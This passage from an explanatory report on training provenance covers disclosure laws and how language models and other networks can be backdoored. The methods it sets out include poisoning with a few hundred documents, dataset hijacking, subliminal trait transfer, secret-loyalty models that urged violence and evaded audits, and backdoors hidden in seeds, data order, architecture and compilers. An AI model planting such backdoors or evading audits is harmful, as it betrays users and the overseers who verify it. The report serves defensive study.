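The records are still rare elsewhere. Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, told a conference in October that AI models remain outside SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials. They pointed to unsigned models, training environments that nobody can verify, and pipeline histories that someone could alter without detection. Even unsigned disclosure is uncommon. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

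### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The duty began in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission will not audit the content itself, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

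The first public summaries give little detail. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave most summaries a C for transparency. The template calls for the names of the websites the developer crawled, but no provider gave them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public web archive released in dated versions, but not which version.

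California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers matters such as the sources, the collection dates and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March a federal judge declined to block the law, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

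These summaries may help an author who suspects that a developer used a particular book, but they are of little use to a buyer worried about backdoors. A buyer who doesn't know which version of an archive the developer used cannot obtain the same files or compare their hashes. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a high-level description of billions of documents would not reveal them.

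### What keeping the records costs

Keeping these records takes little extra computing in all of the systems that anyone has measured. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla conclude that keeping the lists of inputs complete takes the most work. They studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that keeps a list of inputs for each step of a machine learning pipeline and reruns a step only if something on its list has changed. Of the 711 projects whose current lists they could examine, 66% had at least one step that relied on a code file missing from its list.

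Most of these gaps are usually harmless, but 3.3% of the 38,083 changes to the projects led the tool to reuse an old result even though relevant code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 such cases by hand. An input really was missing in 36, and the change had plausibly altered the result in 14.

One case came from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the script that evaluates the valuation model. The line was meant to keep estimates at 1 or above but capped them at 1 instead. The script wasn't on the list of inputs, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation and a gate would have accepted it. The office added its scripts to the lists that August, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found no such errors in the next 141 changes.

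These were honest oversights, but someone could use the same kind of gap to plant a backdoor in a file that the record doesn't cover, so complete lists also matter for premise 2. Software can do much of the listing. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added every code file that a step imports, the share of changes with a wrongly reused result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run again rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Their method still misses data from outside the project and files that a program finds only while it is running, and a dishonest developer could hide something in either.

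## Why data of known origin can still carry a trigger

Suppose the bank's records are complete and true. The bank knows which broker sold the loan applications, which program removed the incomplete ones, and that nobody has altered the files since. Premise 1, that the recipe contains nothing planted, can still be false, because someone may have tampered with the applications before the broker hashed them. A language model's training text comes from millions of websites, so anyone who can publish a web page has the same opportunity. How much this matters depends on how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor and whether an inspector could find that data.

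### How few documents it takes

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, large models would be protected, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

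"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment with 72 language models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each combination was run with three random seeds. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

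To test whether the backdoor worked, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. It worked even on the 13-billion-weight model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so that the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

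Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These experiments have limits. The leading models are far larger than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than approving one applicant's loan. Further training on clean text can also gradually weaken a backdoor, as it did in a separate experiment with a model that switched from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

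Later studies found that clean training removes some backdoors but not others. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights started on poisoned web text, and their backdoors survived clean later stages of training modelled on those of Olmo 3. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. A verifier who doesn't know what the backdoor is cannot tell whether clean training has removed it.

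### Getting bad data into a public dataset

It is easy to write 250 documents but harder to ensure that they end up in a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

Many image datasets of the time contained only web addresses and captions, because the images themselves took up too much space or raised copyright problems. Each user had to download the images from those addresses. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in a dataset of 400 million. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier attacks of this kind and found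 no sign of any.

Hashes stop this attack. The publisher adds a hash of each image to the list, and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. This check also discards good data, because even harmless resizing changes an image's hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

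Hashes don't protect against a page that was poisoned before the publisher hashed it. Wikipedia releases regular snapshots, and its software copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Volunteers would usually undo the edit soon, but the snapshot would keep the poisoned version, with a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to prevent anything on that scale. Souly and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned data that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-weight model.

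Wikipedia could defend itself by copying articles in random order, or by holding back each snapshot until trusted moderators have had time to correct it. The web archive Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page against. A provenance record for a page in the archive can establish the page's address, content and capture date, but not who wrote it or why.

### What an inspector can find

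If the attacker succeeds, an inspector might still find the poison by reading the data. The formula for random tests of a model also applies to random samples of documents. If a fraction *p* of the documents are bad, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one is

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

With 250 bad documents among a billion, *p* is 0.00000025 and *N* is about 12 million. At one minute per document, that is 200,000 hours of reading, or a hundred people working for a year. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad document, and a reader who recognises only half of them needs a sample twice as large.

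The bank's dataset is much smaller. If someone had altered 250 of its million loan applications, a random sample of about 12,000 would probably include at least one of them, and one person could read that sample in five weeks. The bank's main difficulty would be recognizing an altered application, because one relabelled from "reject" to "approve" looks like any other that a loan officer generously approved.

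If the trigger is a fixed phrase, an inspector who finds one bad document can sometimes find the others by searching the dataset for that phrase.

Software can scan all the training data, so it doesn't have to sample. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents past it, an attacker has to plant 250,000, which is still only about 0.0003% of the data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that each document has the same small chance of getting through. An attacker who knows how the filter works can do better by writing documents that it always misses, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and divide knowledge of them among several teams.

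False alarms are the other problem. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand will flag a million clean documents in a dataset of a billion. The developer must either pay people to read them or throw them away and accept a somewhat worse model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gibberish after an odd phrase at least gives a reader or a filter something to notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that have no visible connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

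1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a model with about 7 billion weights chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before the training and in 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, chose cats 2.9% of the time.

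One common explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A reader who inspects the lists sees only numbers, but a student that starts from the same weights learns to imitate the teacher's choices, and the easiest adjustment that does this also gives it the liking for cats.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They found it when they trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but it vanished when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one setting, a student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as during training. With no instructions it named them in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the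 method can transmit a backdoor as well as a preference, but again only in the right set-up.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presented a sturdier version. Fine-tuning a model on short, ordinary answers to everyday questions made it favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, even when a different family of models had written the answers. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, including rewording every answer and using a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones, and training on the remaining data still produced the bias. The best defence was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have, and it stopped only one of four attacks.

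The same filters caught every example of a conventional backdoor built around a strange trigger word, so weak filters don't explain this. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which the fondness for Catholicism appeared mainly when the user mentioned Ronald Reagan. This version survived both the informed judge and the rewriting.

This attack demands far more access than Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000, because the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. In most experiments, every example was poisoned. A supplier who sells a complete fine-tuning dataset could do this, as could an employee who generates one, but a stranger with a few hundred web pages could not. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing odd in the examples,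 but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would.

An attacker may not have to write any training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, which gives a model a bias by choosing certain pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset. Every pair is genuine and its record of origin is true. A provenance record helps only if it also covers the selection. If the company has to name the program that selected the pairs, a verifier can rerun it and would notice a hand-picked subset. The verifier would still have to judge whether the declared selection rule is innocent.

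### The same attack seen from the data and from the model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used the same attack to compare what an auditor can learn from the training data and from the finished model. They gave Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. If a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

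The training data consisted of about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the assistant showed the loyal behaviour. In others, it refused when the user's views did not meet the condition or the conversation was about a different politician. These counterexamples kept the loyalty narrow. The models showed the loyal behaviour in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was missing, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

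Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by five methods that need no access to the weights:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties;
- writing the first words of its answer, to lead it into a confession;
- doing the same in a private scratchpad where the model plans its answer;
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a raw text;
- starting a conversation and letting the model write both sides of it.

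They repeated each audit at several levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor knew about secret loyalties, and at the third, the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate this one. In more than 3,000 attempts at these three levels, across all the models in the study, no method exposed the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions. Petri, a program that conducts audits automatically, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then the result was hard to interpret, because the smallest untouched model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits.

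For the other half of the comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on poisoned data diluted with ordinary conversations. They drew 100 random transcripts from each mixture and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of transcripts rated 5 that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared when its condition was met | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
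|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Dilution hardly weakened the attack, and audits of these three models succeeded even less often than before, at most once in 30 attempts when the auditor knew the politician's name. The attack was still detectable from the data. Lamerton and Roger argue that one correctly flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation, and on this evidence an auditor with the dataset has a much better chance of finding the attack than one with only the model.

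The counts are tiny, but they suggest why precision fell. Each sample of 100 produced two false alarms, whatever the dilution, while the number of true alarms fell roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned transcripts. So the monitor may have performed about equally well each time, catching around 40% of the poisoned transcripts and wrongly flagging around 2% of the rest. At those rates, a dataset with 250 poisoned documents in a billion would yield about 100 true alarms and 20 million false ones. A monitor for web pages would have different error rates, but its false alarm rate would need to be vastly lower than 2% to be useful.

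Two features of the experiment also made the poisoned data easier for the monitor to detect. First, the poisoned transcripts openly showed an assistant encouraging violence, so anyone who read one would know that something was wrong. Lamerton and Roger accept that subliminal methods might get past such a monitor. Second, the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 examples to train, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, trained by the same method, worked every time after fewer than 900. If complicated behaviours generally need more examples, they will be easier to find in the data than simple ones, but a single comparison is weak evidence that they do.

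### Data generated midway through training

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, sometimes including earlier versions of the same model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, singles out data produced during training. An attacker with access to the half-trained model could study its weights to find innocent-looking examples that push those weights in a chosen direction. Forethought therefore suggests that developers add such data only if they have tracked and vetted its provenance.

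Having the trainer commit to the data before the run begins would help to enforce this, because nobody could later add examples made to fit the half-trained weights. An insider could still do a trial run first and study the weights from that, so a commitment makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. For data that have to come later, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example. Subliminal learning in its original form works only when teacher and student come from the same base model, so the most suspect examples are those written by a model closely related to the one in training, and a developer needs the record to identify them.

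Forethought also wants developers to keep all their training data in a tamper-proof form, so that auditors of the finished model can consult it. In January 2026, it thought audits without access to the weights could probably catch a secret loyalty in then-current models. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this, at least for narrow loyalties, and make the stored data more useful.

### Fewer suspects, and a way back

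Provenance cannot show that data are clean, but it reduces the number of people who could have poisoned them. If the broker hashed the loan applications in March, only someone with access to them before then could have altered the version the bank's records describe. For public web text, that number remains very large, though dates help a little. A page archived in 2010 is unlikely to contain a trigger aimed at a 2026 language model.

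A smaller pool also makes inspection more practical. Suppose provenance lets an inspector set aside 99% of a billion documents as trustworthy, and all 250 bad ones are in the remaining 10 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample, the inspector would have to read 120,000 documents rather than 12 million, which would take one person about a year. But if the bad documents are instead in a source the inspector trusted, the sample will contain none of them and the result will be falsely reassuring.

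Records are most useful after somebody has discovered a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log every filter and change they apply to their data, so that investigators can later work out where the poisoned data came from. Finding the examples responsible for a known behaviour is still an open problem, but they think it is easier than filtering for every behaviour an attacker might want. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search may be enough. Once investigators have found one bad document, they can use the record of origin to find everything else from the same source, including documents that look harmless. In an attack like Phantom Transfer, nobody can pick out the bad examples one by one, but the record could still help because the developer can discard the supplier's whole dataset.

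The developer then has to retrain, and how much depends on where the poison was. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and repeat only the last stages. If 250 documents were scattered at random through the entire run, the first would appear, on average, after 1/251 of it. That is about four and a half hours into a 47-day run like that of the larger Olmo 3 model, so nearly all the training would have to be repeated. The developer also has to trust that the stored data are the data the model saw. Examples that someone added to the run without declaring them would appear in no record and could enter the new model's training too.

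## Random seeds, starting weights and code as places to hide a backdoor

Even if the company gives the bank clean data and a true record of where the data came from, it still has to choose random numbers, starting weights, the order of the data, the network's design and the software that runs the training. If the declared recipe leaves any of these choices open, premise 2 is false, and the company can plant a backdoor while following the recipe exactly.

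### A backdoor made from random numbers

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for random Fourier features needs nothing except control of the random numbers. The classifier computes

decision on *x* = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. Each *gᵢ* is a list of *d* random numbers from the normal distribution, each *bᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *gᵢ*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The trainer draws the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* once and never changes them. Training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The planter proceeds as follows:

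1. The planter picks a secret list of numbers *s*, most of them zero.
2. The planter draws each *gᵢ* so that it looks like ordinary random numbers, but *gᵢ*·*s* is close to a whole number plus a half.
3. The planter trains the *wᵢ* on the prescribed data by the prescribed method.
4. To use the backdoor, the planter adds *s* to an input.

Adding *s* shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips. This works for any weights *wᵢ*, so a training method designed to resist adversarial examples gives no protection.

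Even an inspector who has the random numbers misses the backdoor, because in almost every direction the *gᵢ* are spread out as Gaussian random numbers should be. They fall into thin, evenly spaced layers only along *s*, a pattern known as "Gaussian pancakes". Detecting these layers without knowing *s* is at least as hard as the lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the customer's data would not rule out this backdoor, unless somebody had also certified the random numbers.

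Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one is easy to steal. Whoever planted it adds the same *s* every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out *s* and use the backdoor too.

The key's value is also doubtful. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, an efficient adversary without the key can do better than the planter can with it. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key was worth having because its holder needs a much smaller change than the roughly √*d* that naturally occurring adversarial examples need, but they did not work out what a clever outsider could achieve. The 2022 construction still proves that a trainer can tamper with the random numbers undetected, but it doesn't give the trainer an advantage over everyone else.

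### When an honest trainer could have produced the same model

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that does give its holder such an advantage. It works on deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by a matrix of normal random numbers to get a shorter list of *m* numbers, and training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither pull similar inputs far apart nor push different ones together.
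- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The planter chooses a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and draws each row of the matrix at random from those whose product with *z* is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input then hardly changes the first layer's output, and the later layers keep the two results close. The holder of *z* can therefore turn any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly the same. This could cause false matches in a system that recognises images by comparing a network's outputs, though it is a different power from being able to get any loan approved.

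Two quantities describe the result. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is the largest gap that any test, however slow, can achieve between the probabilities of raising an alarm on each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

√(*m*/*n*)

The strength of the backdoor is the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference that the holder of *z* achieves. It is at least of the order of

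2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × distortion)

where the distortion measures how far the later layers stretch or shrink distances. Take an image of 10,000 pixels that the first layer compresses to 100 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is about 0.1. An inspector who received an honest or a backdoored model with equal chance would guess correctly about 55% of the time at best. The strength is about 10^27 divided by the distortion, which can itself be large in a deep network.

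An inspector can almost reach that 55% by simply adding up the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The planter has removed nearly all the variation along *z*, so the total is slightly too small on average. In a single model, random variation hides this shift. It would become noticeable over several hundred models from the same trainer, if the trainer had planted a backdoor in every one.

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the pattern that the 2022 backdoor leaves in the weights. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help with the 2026 backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain lists like *z*, although nobody can find them in a feasible time. An inspector who found one would therefore learn nothing about the trainer. Two companies could even deliver identical files, and only one company would have a backdoor, because only that company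 would know *z*. Examining the weights therefore can't show what the trainer knows. The data, the code and the updates are also the same in both cases, so the only relevant evidence is about how the trainer got the first matrix.

The result covers a narrow class of networks. Today's language models train their first layer along with the rest, so a planted matrix would change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor like theirs, planted in the starting weights, could survive ordinary gradient updates. The requirement to preserve distances also rules out many common designs, including most classifiers, which end by reducing a long list of numbers to a few classes. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their method on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison, compressing 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size 2^(*n*/*m*)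 is about 8, which is less than its divisor, √(*nm*), so the theorem does not guarantee any advantage.

In practice the backdoor may be stronger than the theorem guarantees. In separate tests with *n* = 100, adding the planted *z* changed the first layer's output by 200 to 400 million times less than adding the best list found by three search algorithms. Backdoors that strong are no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would find them, but they have not proved it.

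### Taking the choice away from the trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them properly, or several parties can generate them together.

If the bank supplies the numbers, the company can't plant anything in them, but the bank can. That may not matter when the bank is the model's only user, but it would if a regulator supplied the numbers for a model that millions of people rely on. It is safer for the verifier to supply only a short seed, which a public generator expands into the numbers. To plant *z*, someone has to choose it first and then build the matrix around it, and nobody knows how to find a seed that produces such a matrix.

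A proof that the starting weights were properly sampled has to show where the numbers came from, because any list of numbers could in principle have come up by chance. For example, the trainer might prove that a public generator produces those weights from a particular seed. The verifier then has to know that the trainer could not pick the seed freely.

Joint generation, or coin flipping, works even if most of the parties are dishonest. Each party picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the parties reveal their numbers and combine them, for instance by adding them and keeping the last digits. If at least one party chose at random, the result is random, because the others committed before they could see that party's number. However, the last party to reveal can work out the result in advance and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes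 the result. The rules therefore have to specify what happens to a party that drops out.

Choi and colleagues propose a scheme that needs no outside party during training. The trainer hashes each item *d₁*, …, *dₐ* in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number *r* of its choice, and hashes the result:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d₁*) ∘ *H*(*d₂*) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*)

*H* is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. Public generators expand the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, so a verifier who has only the hashes of the data can recompute the seed and check both. The number *r* lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with different random numbers. Choi and colleagues designed the scheme to stop trainers from forging transcripts, and say that their method as a whole cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. But the scheme does make it much harder to plant a backdoor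 in the random numbers.

The added difficulty depends on how many attempts the planter needs. For Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, at the strength in their theorem, the chance that an honestly drawn matrix suits a particular *z* is less than about 2^−*n*. With *n* = 784 pixels, a trainer who tried all 2^32 values of *r* would have a chance of only about 2^−752. The trainer can also get a fresh set of seeds by swapping two items in the dataset, but no feasible number of swaps would make success likely.

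The scheme gives less protection against anything that needs only a moderately rare seed. A company that can quickly test a billion seeds can pick one with a property that turns up once in a billion. The bank could prevent this by waiting until the company has committed to the data and to *r*, and then adding its own random number to the hash, so that the company gets only one seed.

The data must also exist before the seed is computed. A trainer that receives several large datasets one after another can compute a new seed for each. Choi and colleagues say the scheme does not suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training.

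### The order of the data

Order affects the result because each update changes the weights at which the trainer computes the next gradient. Suppose the model with weights *w* trains on batch A and then on batch B, with a small learning rate η. The new weights are approximately

*w* − η(∇A + ∇B) + η² *H*_B ∇A

where ∇A and ∇B are the gradients at *w*, and *H*_B describes how the gradient on B changes as the weights change. In the opposite order, the last term is η² *H*_A ∇B. Because η² is tiny, swapping two batches hardly matters. Over a long run, though, a deliberately chosen order can make these small terms add up.

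*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much data order can matter. A small network was trained on 0.3% of the possible problems in arithmetic with remainders. With a new random order on each pass through the data, it got 0.30% of the test problems right after 5,000 passes. With either of two fixed orders, it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes. Another order prevented it from learning at all. All the runs used the same correct examples, so an audit of the data's content would have found no difference. The task was a toy problem with an unusually regular structure, and LeDoux did not plant a backdoor.

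In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled images. A batch affects an update only through its gradient, and different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker therefore computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would give, tries 300 random selections of clean images, and trains the model on the one whose gradient is closest. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches. When a large flag-like pattern covered the image, the model chose the attacker's class 91% of the time on average, compared with more than 99% when the attacker altered the data directly. The 91% figure varied widely between target classes and came from an attacker who could read the model's weights during training. An attacker without this access reached 68% at best. A trigger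 of nine white lines worked only 34% of the time, even when the attacker had access to the weights.

This attack changes more than the order of the images, because it repeats some and may omit others. A verifier who checks that each image appears exactly once per pass would stop it. Shumailov and colleagues also tested attacks that pass this check, but those only damaged accuracy. Rearranging whole batches lowered an image classifier's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and rearranging the images within batches lowered it nearly to the level of random guessing. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports much milder damage from a short run of badly ordered examples, after which the network went on learning. Ordinary accuracy tests would reveal severe damage.

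Someone other than the trainer may tamper with the order of the training data. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the program that fetches data in advance as places where an attacker could do this, and different organisations may control them. If the training recipe specifies only "shuffle the data", there would be no way to notice the change. Shumailov and colleagues want developers to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. If the order follows from a certified seed, a verifier can compute which batch the model should have been trained on at each step.

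### The design of the network

A backdoor in a network's design can survive deleting the weights and training again on clean data, although this removes backdoors in the data or the weights. The attacker adds a path from the input towards the output that reacts strongly to a particular pattern. The path is built from operations with no trainable weights, so training can't change it, and it is the same in every model with that design.

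*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three attacks on an image classifier: poisoned data, edited weights and an altered design. Each initially worked more than 90% of the time. The defender then replaced all the weights with new random ones and trained the network on a different task, recognising faces. This removed the first two backdoors, but with the altered design, the trigger still cut accuracy to chance by making the network label every face as Will Smith. The altered network was also somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a later attack on a network's design that still worked 96.2% of the time after the same treatment, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor in the weights.

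Language models are open to a similar attack. Das (2026), a researcher at the security firm RUDRA, presented a backdoor for an 8-billion-weight model that Cisco uses in its security products. The backdoor consists of 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two layers, and a hidden phrase activates it. According to Das, the altered model passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. That is possible only if somebody computed the hashes after the insertion or left the new weights out of the comparison.

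A network's design is easier for a verifier to check than its weights, because a few hundred lines of readable code can define a network with billions of weights. The bank can also insist on a standard published design and compare the company's version with it line by line. It should not repeat the training with a network definition that it took from the company and never read, because any backdoor in that definition would also end up in the bank's own model.

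### Starting weights from somebody else's model

Many developers download a trained model and adapt it instead of starting from random weights, so everything that went into that model becomes an input to theirs.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious supplier could put a backdoor in such a model. The attack starts with an honestly trained image classifier and changes some of the weights in its last layers. The change combines a faint signal along a secret direction, which carries the trigger through to the chosen class, with random noise that hides the signal. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Three established detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy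 might notice the larger losses.

Choudhary and colleagues also prove that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, assuming that a standard statistical problem is hard. But the clean model in the proof is the original with noise added. A buyer could refuse any model with signs of added noise, whether or not it also contains a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* criticises this choice of clean model because training does not naturally produce such weights. Its own backdoor strengthens a direction the network has already learned, so it needs no added noise, but it is only conjectured to be undetectable.

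Fine-tuning the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened it in some networks but not in others. A supplier could also use Goldwasser and colleagues' method for making a network immune to gradient updates. A customer would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so the supplier would want to protect only the part of the network that contains the backdoor.

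The bank can complete the recipe by recording the downloaded model's hash, but to satisfy premise 1 it must still find out whether anyone planted a backdoor in those weights. For that it needs the recipe for the downloaded model and for each earlier model it was built from, back to one that started from random numbers. This is possible in principle for a fully documented family such as Olmo 3, but not for most downloadable models, because their developers don't name the training data.

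### Training code and compilers

The training code is another input, and a small change to it can have the same effect as poisoned data. Choudhary and colleagues mention "blind" backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a malicious goal to the code that computes the loss. Each update then moves the weights towards the backdoor as well as towards the intended task. Because the dataset is clean, auditing it would not reveal the attack, but reviewing the code might.

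Reading the code is not always enough either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack makes use of the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and has three steps:

1. He changed a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password while translating it. Anyone reading the login program's source code would find nothing wrong, but the change was still visible in the source code of the compiler.
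2. Compilers are programs too, and an existing compiler translates each new version. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the translation.
3. He translated this compiler once and then restored its original, clean source code.

From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contained both changes, and so did every login program it compiled. Neither change appeared in any source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use code they did not write.

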